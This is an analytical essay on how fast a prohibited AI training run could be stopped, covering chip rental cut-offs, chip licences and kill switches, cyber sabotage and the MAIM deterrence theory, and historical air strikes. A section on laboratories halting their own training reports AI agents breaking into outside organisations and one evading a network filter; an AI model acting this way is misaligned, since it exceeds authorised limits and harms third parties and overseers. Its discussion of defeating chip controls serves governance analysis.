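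The cut-off was much broader than the order required because Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign nationals from other users and so disabled both models for everyone (Hindustan Times' *Why the US restricted & then restored Anthropic's most powerful AI models*). Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after two weeks. The government lifted the order on 30 June but reserved the right to reimpose it, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring general access the next day (NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026)).

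The US halted sales of chip-design software to China almost as quickly. Synopsys, one of the main suppliers, received the government's letter on 29 May 2025 and stopped sales and services in China at about the same time. The US government withdrew the restriction on 2 July as part of a trade truce. Chip-design software usually runs on the customer's own computers under time-limited licence keys, so halting sales and support does not immediately stop a design already under way.

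Microsoft suspended the email and Teams accounts of Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner backed by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Particle.news' *Microsoft Restores Services to Nayara Energy Ahead of Delhi High Court Hearing* puts the suspension around 22 July, while Rediff (2025) puts it on a Monday, apparently 28 July. The earlier date is more plausible, because by 28 July Nayara had already sued and the court had issued notice on its petition. Microsoft restored the accounts two days later, shortly before the hearing.

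Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* reports that Nayara had in the meantime turned to the Indian internet company Rediff for temporary communications. The refinery reduced its output, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. A laboratory would have more trouble replacing 3,000 rented chips than Nayara had replacing its email.

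Microsoft took much longer when it had to establish the facts first. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft announced an outside review nine days later, and on 25 September it said it had disabled some of the unit's cloud and AI services. According to the Guardian, the unit had moved the recordings within days of the first report. A laboratory that expected a cut-off could do the same with its latest checkpoint. Copying a 5-terabyte checkpoint over a 10-gigabit connection takes little more than an hour.

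### Rented AI chips

The US rule of November 2026 is the closest precedent for cutting a laboratory off from computing power. It took effect on 19 November, three days after the announcement. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the 90-day grace period for existing services runs from publication, so it ends on 17 February 2027.

Some companies reacted long before that deadline. By 19 November, the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI had reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal to rent Nvidia chips in Indonesia (The Jakarta Post, *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia*, 2026). Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* describes sellers telling cloud providers to drop Chinese customers altogether, which goes further than the rule requires.

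By early December, another Chinese laboratory, Z.ai, was behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot warned that its major releases might come more than a year apart instead of every six months (The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*). But Moonshot's Indonesian cluster was not due to start operating until 2027 at the earliest, so cancelling it did not interrupt a training run.

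Action against Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China, was far slower. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) cites an official timeline in which the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. The department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, as Tang reports. The government did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until November 2026.

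Even then, Megaspeed did not lose its data centres at once. One landlord, DayOne, told its banks it would end a Megaspeed unit's contracts for 18 megawatts of capacity within 90 days, according to Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens*. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, 18 megawatts can power nearly 13,000 of them. At the speed assumed in the opening case, those chips could perform about 4×10²⁵ operations in 90 days, 40 times the treaty limit.

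Governments allow these grace periods partly to avoid disrupting lawful customers. In guidance discussed by Holland & Knight (2026), the Commerce Department told genuine data-centre operators that they could keep using chips they already had "until further notice". An AI agreement could exclude prohibited training runs from any grace period, but the provider would still have to identify the customer responsible.

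A violator could also spread its run across several providers. The American threshold, about 750 H100s, applies to one data centre or a group of linked ones. Four separate rentals just below that threshold would supply almost all of the 3,000 chips in the opening case. Using them together for a single run would probably count as linking them under the rule, but each provider might see only its own part.

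Uncertainty about legal authority can cause further delay. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department used to advise that export controls did not cover renting out computing power. The department had supported a bill to extend its powers, which suggests it doubted that existing law was enough. The House passed that bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not approved it by late November. A government that discovers such a gap in its powers after confirming a violation may have to either wait for new legislation or issue an order that a court could suspend.

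### Laboratories that stopped their own training

The laboratory's own staff can stop a run by cancelling the job, without any of these legal steps. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in 2026 after their models acted outside authorised limits. Most of the dates of discovery and halt are those of public statements, so the companies may have acted earlier.

| Company | Incident | Discovery | Halt |
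|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11–13 July | 20 July | Two-week pause in some training, disclosed 18 August |
| OpenAI | 20 September | By 25 September | Affected run stopped; wider pause announced by 25 September |
| Anthropic | From April | By 30 July | Several weeks' pause in some training, disclosed 31 August |

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI then moved to contain them.

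On 7 August, OpenAI paused any internal work on its unreleased GPT-6 Astra model that did not meet stricter controls. On 18 August, 29 days after discovering its role, it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it planned to release. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August.

OpenAI reacted faster in September. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and within five days it announced a pause in all other training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and any use that gave them access to tools. The Press Trust of India reported that this incident triggered the wider pause, but the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer,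 which would make the response much slower than five days.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during wrongly configured tests. Some of the break-ins happened in April, at least three months before the disclosure. Its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted external hacking tests and suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks.

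These companies had full access to their own systems and spent most of the recorded time either unaware of the problem or deciding what to do. A confirmed treaty violation removes the delay from being unaware. If the violator's government gave in to pressure on day 70 and its laboratory complied as quickly as Anthropic did with the June order, the run would stop that night. But the laboratory could resume the run later, as OpenAI did with its delayed run.

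### Chips that need permission to run

Some researchers want the chips themselves to enforce a halt, so that it does not depend on the operator's cooperation. With an offline licence, this would work as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own identity, a protected clock or counter, and a way to recognise the licensing authority's digital signature.
2. The authority signs a licence for that chip, for example for the next 30 days.
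3. The data centre loads the licence, and the chip checks the signature and runs normally.
4. If the licence expires before a new one arrives, the chip stops or slows down.

The authority can cut off a violator by refusing to renew its licence, so the longest delay is the time remaining on that licence. Suppose the chips in the opening case carry such licences, and governments decide on day 50, ten days after confirmation, to stop renewing them. In the worst case, the laboratory renewed all of them just before the decision, and every chip runs for a full licence term. If the expiry dates are spread evenly instead, the chips stop one by one, and the laboratory gets half as much extra computation as in the worst case.

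| Licence period | Last chip stops by | Run complete if the laboratory renewed all licences on day 50 | Run complete if expiry dates are evenly spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | Day 57 | 57% | 53.5% |
| 30 days | Day 80 | 80% | 65% |

Either period would stop this run before it ended. In the worst case, a licence has to be shorter than 50 days to stop the run in time, because 60 days are left at confirmation and the decision takes ten. If governments took 40 days to decide, a seven-day licence would still stop the run by day 87, but a 30-day licence could let it finish.

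If the authority must approve each renewal of a short licence, a deadlock between governments stops the chips, just as a deadlock under snapback brings back sanctions. But an administrative failure would also stop lawful users' chips, and seven-day licences would leave at most a week to fix it before that happened.

A licence could instead cover a fixed number of operations, so an owner would gain nothing by setting back the clock. The authority would have to account for utilisation when choosing the number, because an allowance based on 30 days at a chip's rated speed would last 75 days at 40 percent utilisation.

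Remote disabling means sending the chip a signed command to switch off. It could act within seconds, but an owner who expects the command can block it by disconnecting the data centre from outside networks. Disconnecting doesn't get the owner around an offline licence, because the chip eventually stops without renewals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also suggests hardware that would automatically shut down large clusters once they exceeded a threshold.

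Location checks only establish where a chip is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a trusted server at a known place contacts the chip, which answers with proof of its identity. The time this takes limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 km away. The owner can delay the response, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make it arrive sooner than the signal's speed allows. The chip proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

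In the opening case, the chips might be where their owner had declared them, so a location check would find nothing wrong. Location checks are more useful before a violation, for keeping chips out of secret data centres.

### What exists and what is only proposed

| Mechanism | Status | Can it stop a run? |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a cloud account | In use | Yes, if the provider controls the chips |
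| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software | In use on over 100,000 chips | No, it reports which chips a customer has and where |
| Location checks by response time | Demonstrated on H100s | No |
| Secure processor added to existing chips | Proposed; estimated in 2024 to need under two years to design and test | Possibly, depending on the design |
| Offline licences for AI chips | Proposed | Yes, when the licence expires |
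| Remote disabling | Proposed | Yes, if the command reaches the chip |

American legislation has focused on the location of chips. In March 2026, a House committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0, but that version required neither location tracking nor remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* describes a later version that would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips. On 3 December, the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress still had to pass.

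The act would not let anyone switch off a diverted chip. Representative Bill Foster, one of its sponsors, plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

In March 2026, a chip industry association that includes Nvidia objected even to tracking requirements, calling them untested and potentially unworkable. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence (CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*).

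This concession covered tracking but not remote disabling. Nvidia had rejected remote disabling in August 2025, in a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, which argued that hackers and hostile governments could exploit any built-in switch. Days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over suspicions that its H20 chip, designed for the Chinese market, might allow tracking or remote shutdown. The American bills would probably increase such suspicions. A state might accept chips that can be disabled remotely only if it shared control of the switch, but then a state that violated the agreement could try to block the switch from being used.

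Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of the verification methods they studied needed years of development. They were more optimistic about one version of the added secure processor, which engineers could fit to chips already in use. An enclosure around it would destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. Technicians would still have to fit these devices before a violation, with the owner's consent.

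### Chips that no supplier can switch off

A state that trains on its own chips in its own buildings doesn't need a foreign cloud provider. ServerNews' *Alibaba и ByteDance натренировались тренировать передовые ИИ-модели в ЦОД Юго-Восточной Азии* cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their leading models in South-East Asia, while DeepSeek trained in China on stockpiled Nvidia chips. The November rule could interrupt training at Alibaba and ByteDance but not at DeepSeek.

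Other restricted chips are in China too. *Jensen Huang exit, US scrutiny imperil US$3 billion in Chinese AI projects*, in The Business Times, reports that Reuters examined Chinese procurement and investment documents and found computing projects worth over $3 billion that relied on restricted Nvidia chips. The total includes planned data centres as well as finished ones, but some of the chips were already running. A government planning a secret violation would have good reason to use chips like these, or domestic ones, instead of renting computing power abroad.

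Licences would also leave out older chips unless their owners agreed to have them modified. If computing capacity doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, and every new chip needs a licence, unlicensed chips would provide only about 6 percent of total capacity after two years. But 3,000 of those older chips would be enough for the run in the opening case.

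## Cyber sabotage as a fast response

A cyberattack might disable chips that no supplier can switch off. Responders could launch it from abroad without the consent of the violator, its suppliers or the other parties to the agreement, and some attacks work within minutes. The best-known theory of deterrence between AI powers relies heavily on cyber sabotage.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) named the theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

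The argument starts from the claim that superintelligence in one state's hands threatens every other state, because that state can dominate its rivals if it keeps control of the system and endangers everyone if it loses control. Rivals therefore have a strong motive to disable the project, and Hendrycks and his co-authors think those rivals also have the means. Large data centres are hard to defend, and burying one would make construction take three to five times as long. A government that understands this will expect sabotage before its project is finished, so it has little reason to try for dominance.

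Rivals would begin with espionage and covert sabotage. If that failed, they would openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and after that they might use physical force. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to develop more ways to disrupt AI projects with cyberattacks so they don't have to resort to missiles.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes MAIM as the situation AI powers are already in, with or without a treaty. It also argues that a treaty probably wouldn't hold without MAIM, because states that don't fear force would be likely to break their promises. In the opening case, the agreement could set the limit on training, and the other parties could threaten to sabotage any run that exceeded it. The value of that threat depends on how soon they could have an attack ready and how much training time the violator would lose.

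### What Stuxnet achieved, and how long it took

Stuxnet, malware that damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, is the usual example of such sabotage. Researchers generally attribute it to the United States and Israel. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) tried to reconstruct its effects from international inspectors' reports. The earliest date in the table comes from the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), and the rest come from the 2010 paper. A cascade is a linked group of 164 centrifuges.

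| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2007 | An earlier version of Stuxnet is apparently active |
| Early or mid-2009 | A later version may have reached Iranian computers |
| November 2009 | Natanz has 8,692 centrifuges installed, its peak |
| November 2009 to January 2010 | At least 11 cascades suffer a major problem |
| Late 2009 or early 2010 | Iran replaces about 1,000 centrifuges |
| August 2010 | Six cascades in the same part of the plant are still out of use |
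| November 2010 | Iran temporarily halts enrichment without giving a reason |

The known damage came about two years after the earlier version and several months after the later one. Natanz's control systems had no internet connection, so the malware could reach them only when somebody carried it in, probably unknowingly. The attackers also needed detailed knowledge of the plant, including some that even the inspectors lacked, and they must have begun collecting it before 2007.

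Analysts disagree about how far the attack set Iran back. The 1,000 centrifuges were 11.5 percent of the peak number, and up to 10 percent broke in an ordinary year. Iran's output of enriched uranium rose significantly in the same winter and then held steady for months. Albright's institute later concluded, in an assessment quoted by the Iran Times, that Stuxnet slowed the plant's expansion in 2010 but did not delay the build-up of enriched uranium.

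Some evidence suggests that Stuxnet had a larger effect. The same assessment estimated that Iran might have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges. Iran had already installed 9,000 and lost about 1,000 to routine breakage, which left enough for 2,000 to 5,000 more. Stuxnet would then have used up between a fifth and a half of that reserve. The plant also needed more raw uranium than before for the same output, though Albright and colleagues could not tell whether Stuxnet was the reason. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, raised the possibility that Stuxnet also caused the halt in November 2010.

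A loss of that size would hardly affect a training run. If an attack permanently removes a share p of the chips, and the laboratory can't replace them, then

delay = time left in the run × p ÷ (1 − p)

Suppose the attack hits the opening case's laboratory on day 50, when 50 days of training remain. Losing 11.5 percent of its 3,000 chips would delay the model by six and a half days, and losing half would delay it by 50 days. To delay it by a year, the attackers would have to destroy about 88 percent of the chips.

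### Preparing an attack and carrying it out

Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma*, offers a general explanation for such results. A cyber operation exploits weaknesses in somebody else's computers, and it usually has to do so in secret. This makes it hard to achieve three things at once:

- speed, the time from starting the operation to producing an effect
- intensity, which covers how badly each target suffers and how many targets there are
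- control over the target system and over the effects.

A gain in speed, intensity or control usually means a loss in the other two. Attackers in a hurry have less time to study the system, so they tend to do less damage or damage they didn't intend. Maschmeyer tested the theory on five major disruptive operations in the Russia-Ukraine conflict and found evidence to support it. Stuxnet also fits, as it was slow and still spread well beyond its target.

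In a later article, *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, Maschmeyer (2022) concluded that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the goal becomes more important and more urgent. Stopping a prohibited training run with 60 days left is both important and urgent. In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, Healey (2022) objected that such a low estimate of the usefulness of cyber operations ignores several key factors.

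For responders, though, the total length of an operation matters less than how long it takes after the violation is confirmed, and they can do much of the work before then. Modern War Institute's *The Myth of Cyberwar and the Realities of Subversion* describes how hackers first gain access to and control over a system without alerting the victim. If the government's hackers have already done this when it confirms the violation, the implementation delay may be only hours. The table shows the effect in the opening case, using a decision time of ten days and hypothetical preparation times.

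| Access to the laboratory's systems | Earliest attack | Training left |
|---|---|---|
| In place before the violation | Day 50 | 50 days |
| 45 days of preparation, starting at detection | Day 75 | 25 days |
| 45 days of preparation, starting at confirmation | Day 85 | 15 days |
| Six months of preparation, starting at detection | Day 210 | None |

If a government starts preparing the attack when it detects a possible violation, instead of waiting for confirmation, it gains ten days and can still call the attack off. But the preparations might be discovered, which could turn a suspicion into a diplomatic dispute.

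Some governments may already have the access they need. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of MAIM, points out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. It also calls security at most AI laboratories remarkably lax.

Access gained in advance can be lost. The operator may update its software, replace its machines or discover the intruder. Suppose, for illustration, that an intruder has a 10 percent chance each month of losing a given route into a data centre. The chance that the route still worked after a year would be 0.9¹², or 28 percent. With three independent routes, the chance that at least one still worked would be 63 percent. In practice the routes would rarely be independent, since an operator that finds one intruder will search for others.

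A violator can also choose where to train. Foreign agencies have probably concentrated on well-known laboratories and declared data centres, so a government planning a secret run would do better to use a new team at a new facility with no connection to outside networks. Responders would then learn the target's location only when they detected the violation.

Keeping access ready could also strain the agreement. If one party found another's software inside a data centre that was complying with the limit, it would have trouble telling whether the software was there to prepare for a treaty response, to prepare for an unprovoked attack, or to steal.

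### Interruption, lasting damage and quiet corruption

An attack that only interrupts the run delays it by little more than the length of the outage. To delay the model by two months, responders would have to keep the cluster down for about that long while the operator worked to find the cause and cut off their access.

Cutting the power can harm some kinds of equipment more than others. After a blackout at Natanz in April 2021, David Albright explained in Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* that operators can restore electricity quickly, but centrifuges may break if they lose power abruptly. AI chips seem to tolerate blackouts better, judging by Reflection AI's repeated power failures.

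Lasting damage to the chips would delay the run for longer, especially if combined with a ban on chip sales. Natanz's designers expected breakages and made centrifuges easy to replace, and Iran could make more. A laboratory under a chip ban would find the damage much harder to repair, because it would have to get replacements from smugglers or other projects.

Attackers could instead corrupt the training process without stopping it, so that the finished model performs poorly. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would be easy to disguise, since normal training runs are unpredictable too. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues, however, that developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they could well notice the problem long before the run ends and return to an earlier checkpoint.

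How much the corruption sets the violator back depends on how long it goes unnoticed. If it begins on day 50 and the laboratory discovers it on day 52, the model is ready on day 102. If the laboratory discovers it on day 80, it has to repeat 30 days of work and finishes on day 130. If the laboratory never notices, it finishes on schedule with a weaker model and may train again. The responders would have trouble telling which of these had happened, and might hold back other measures because they wrongly believed the attack had succeeded. If the laboratory used a corrupted model, the model could also behave in ways nobody intended, which should worry responders who fear losing control of AI.

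Quiet sabotage is also a poor warning to others. Centrifuges at Natanz broke at unusual rates through late 2009 and 2010, and Van Dine recounts that it only later became clear that these were not standard mechanical failures. A government that blames its own engineers for a failed run learns nothing about the risk of cheating. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't require anyone to identify the saboteur, because the general risk of sabotage is enough. That seems right, but the government has to believe that the risk is real, and failures that nobody recognizes as sabotage can't convince it.

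### AI on both sides of the attack

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 suggest that AI could shorten the preparation. AI agents can evidently get into real companies' systems without anyone telling them to. An attacker with such agents could search for weaknesses in many places at once and replace lost access routes more quickly.

An attack by AI agents might not stay secret for long. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents within five days of its start, and a data centre running a prohibited project would presumably watch its network more closely. The agents also exceeded their authorised limits, which in Maschmeyer's terms is a loss of control. A government that wants to stop one training run without damaging hospitals or power grids would have to supervise its agents, which takes time. AI also doesn't speed up the cabinet's decision to attack.

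Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. Hendrycks and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI favours the attacker where operators install updates slowly, as they often do in power and water systems, but that frequently updated software can be more resilient. A training run relies on both kinds of system. A laboratory can update its own software within hours but may have little influence over its power company's security.

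The violator is an AI laboratory with capable models, skilled engineers and thousands of chips, so it is better placed than almost any other target to automate its defence. Responders who have been complying with the agreement may have no stronger model to attack with. AI probably shortens both the time needed to gain access and the time that access lasts. The net effect is unclear, but access left unused for years is likely to become less dependable.

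### Would the threat deter a violator?

Most critics of MAIM have considered a world without an agreement. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves gradually, so there is no obvious moment to attack. MIRI makes the same objection. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a large fleet of AI systems designing their successors without human help would be a clear enough line, and that deterrence often works even when the line is vague. An agreement largely settles this point, because a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is precise and the violator has accepted it.

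MIRI notes that, by some accounts, AI systems improving one another could advance too quickly for rivals to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have this process taking months to years. If they are right, rivals would have time to launch an attack they had already prepared, but perhaps not to plan a new one. MIRI would set the line for responding much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. A large American data centre takes about two years to build, which is long enough to prepare sabotage from scratch, but responders would not have that time if the violator used chips it had already installed.

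Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that the United States and China can observe each other's progress well enough to know when to act. Chips and data centres are imperfect signs of progress, as DeepSeek showed in January 2025 when it surprised officials and markets with a strong model that had cost comparatively little. Progress may also come in sudden bursts or at many sites, and the spying needed to follow it can cause a crisis. A state could therefore sabotage a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this danger but argue that the race for superintelligence creates it with or without MAIM, and they expect inspections to reduce it.

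In the opening case, the violation is already confirmed, which solves part of Arnold's problem. The responders still need to know where the run is and whether copies of the checkpoint exist elsewhere.

An agreement does less to answer the objection that sabotage only delays a project. Wildeford and Delaney expect developers to rebuild data centres or move their training. MIRI reports that in a limited sample of tabletop exercises, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects, and that development slowed but never stopped. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state, because defending against sabotage diverts that state's resources from research, and other states learn from its refusal to back down what kind of state they are dealing with. In the opening case, even a month's delay would help if another measure, such as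 a cut-off of rented chips, took effect in that month.

The limited damage is a more serious weakness for deterrence. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* returns to objections from an earlier RAND study, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, which he wrote with Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. One point from that study, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote, is that a state that halts its program loses about as much as one whose program others sabotage, so it might as well continue. Iklé had made the same complaint about responses that only restore the previous situation.

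Gan's payoffs show how much this matters. Complying is worth 2.5 to the follower and a successful breakout 3.2. Suppose successful sabotage puts both countries back in the pause, and the violator loses only what it spent on development. In Gan's numbers that cost is 0.6 more than the cost of pausing, so a failed attempt is worth 1.9. If q is the chance that the others find the program and stop it, complying is at least as good as cheating when

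2.5 ≥ 3.2 × (1 − q) + 1.9 × q

which requires q to be at least 54 percent. When discovery led to a race, 32 percent was enough. The sabotage also has to succeed for its 54 percent to count, so if attacks worked half the time, even certain discovery would not deter the violator. The responders would need to add some other penalty.

The threat must also be believable. Wildeford and Delaney argue that China might not dare to sabotage an American project, because the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a saboteur acts before the danger materialises and doesn't depend on surviving a first strike. They also say that governments will come to see a bid for superintelligence as the real aggression. An agreement might also make the threat more believable, since the violator would be objecting to the enforcement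 of a limit it had signed.

In experiments described by War on the Rocks, players, including national security experts, were reluctant to escalate over cyberattacks alone, which suggests that the risk of escalation from them may be fairly low. According to the article, it is also doubtful that such operations are a costly enough signal to coerce anyone. Leaders can hide the effects of a secret attack from the public, which makes it easier both to avoid retaliating and to continue the program.

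Mazarr would replace the threat of sabotage with formal mutual promises not to attack AI projects, and would disperse, conceal and defend AI systems so that an attack would be unlikely to succeed. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, want an understanding that nobody will fortify large data centres.

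Strong defences would protect lawful laboratories from an attack based on a mistake, but a laboratory that later broke the limit would keep the same defences. One way around this problem is the joint off-switch that Hendrycks and colleagues mention, which would let several states together disable a project without breaking in. The switch would work only if the violator had accepted it before cheating, as with offline licences, and had connected its prohibited chips to it.

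## How quickly military strikes were decided, and what they delayed

An air strike doesn't require a switch or the violator's earlier consent. Aircraft and missiles usually reach their targets within hours, but governments spent months or years preparing for the best-known strikes on nuclear sites.

### Hours to carry out, months to prepare

| Attack | Earlier steps | Go-ahead | Date of attack | Length of the operation |
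|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel on Iraq's Osirak reactor | Secret and diplomatic pressure from the mid-1970s | October 1980 | 7 June 1981 | About 3 hours |
| Israel on Syria's al Kibar reactor | Israel obtains photographs of the reactor in March 2007 | 5 September 2007 | 6 September 2007 | About 4 hours |
| Israel on Iran's nuclear program | Order to prepare in November 2024 | June 2025 | From 13 June 2025 | 12 days |
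| United States on three Iranian sites | Study of the Fordow enrichment plant from 2009 | 21 June 2025 | 22 June 2025 | 18-hour flight, then 25 minutes of strikes |

Osirak was a reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Israel's cabinet approved an attack on it more than seven months before the aircraft took off. According to the thesis *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, Israel tried to slow the project through diplomacy while it planned the attack. The government wanted to strike before the reactor started up, because bombing it later could have spread radioactive material. The preparation seems to have mattered. Iranian jets had bombed the same reactor in September 1980, on their way home from another raid, and caused only minor damage, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*.

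Israel attacked Syria's reactor within hours of the final decision, but about six months after obtaining photographs of it. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert had first asked the United States to bomb the reactor. According to Fuhrmann, President George W. Bush thought the mission would be easy militarily but expected a severe reaction if he bombed a sovereign country without warning or a public justification. Governments enforcing an AI agreement could at least justify a strike by pointing to a limit the violator had agreed to.

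Israel attacked Iran early on 13 June 2025, the morning after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, but Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said he had ordered the preparations the previous November and had first planned to attack in April. The United States joined nine days after Israel's first strikes. President Trump had said on 19 June that he would decide within two weeks, and American bombers struck two days later. They could strike that quickly because American planners had studied Fordow for about 15 years and already had a bomb designed for such targets.

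If responders in the opening case took six months from first evidence to attack, as Israel did in Syria, they would strike around day 210, long after the run had ended. If they needed only nine days from confirmation, they would strike on day 49. As with a cyberattack, the faster schedule is realistic only if planners knew the building before the violation.

### What attacks on nuclear programs delayed

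*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) studied 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 and found that peacetime attacks only modestly delayed the target's program. Wartime attacks achieved less, because they often missed or the attackers did not know where the critical targets were. The peacetime result rests on few cases. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, on Osirak and al Kibar, and both target countries had concentrated their programs at one site.

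Disabling even a single site can take several attacks. In 1942 British commandos failed to destroy a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water, a material Germany needed for its nuclear research. Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the plant in November 1943 and set production back by a few months. When Germany tried to ship the heavy water out in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it. A delay of a few months matters little to a program that needs years, but it is longer than the 60 days of training left when the violation is confirmed in the opening case.

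An American missile strike in January 1993 is perhaps the closest precedent for enforcing an agreement militarily. The United States hit an enrichment plant at Zaafaraniyah to punish Iraq for obstructing the inspections that the UN had imposed after the Gulf War. Fuhrmann judges that the strike significantly curtailed one of Iraq's methods of enriching uranium. But Iraq had lost a war two years earlier, so it was much weaker than most states that could train a large AI model.

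Kreps and Fuhrmann also noted that the strikes that delayed a program came well before the target was close to a bomb, when international law gives an attacker the least support. The equivalent for AI would be bombing a data centre before anyone had used it to break the limit. Once governments have confirmed a prohibited run, they have better grounds for an attack but only weeks left to carry it out.

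A strike can also lead the target to start a weapons program. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer drew on new Iraqi sources and concluded that Iraq had no nuclear weapons program before the raid and secretly started one because of it. The raid forced Iraq onto a slower technical route, but ten years later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability.

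*The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli security think tank INSS, takes a more favourable view of the raids, arguing that the Iraqi and Syrian programs fell significantly further behind than technical delays alone might have caused. The disagreement is partly about how much of what happened later to credit to the raids. The 1991 war and the inspections that followed ended Iraq's secret program, and without them the Osirak raid might now look like a serious mistake. A laboratory that lost its data centre to a strike would likewise keep its staff and training recipe, and its government might hide the next run better.

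Estimates of the delay from the June 2025 strikes ranged from months to many years.

| Who | Date in 2025 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, in a leaked early assessment | 24 June | A few months |
| Director of the CIA | 25 June | Years to rebuild several key facilities |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | 25 June | Many years before Iran could build a weapon |
| Head of the IAEA | Late June | Some enrichment could resume within months |
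| Pentagon spokesman | 2 July | One to two years, probably closer to two |

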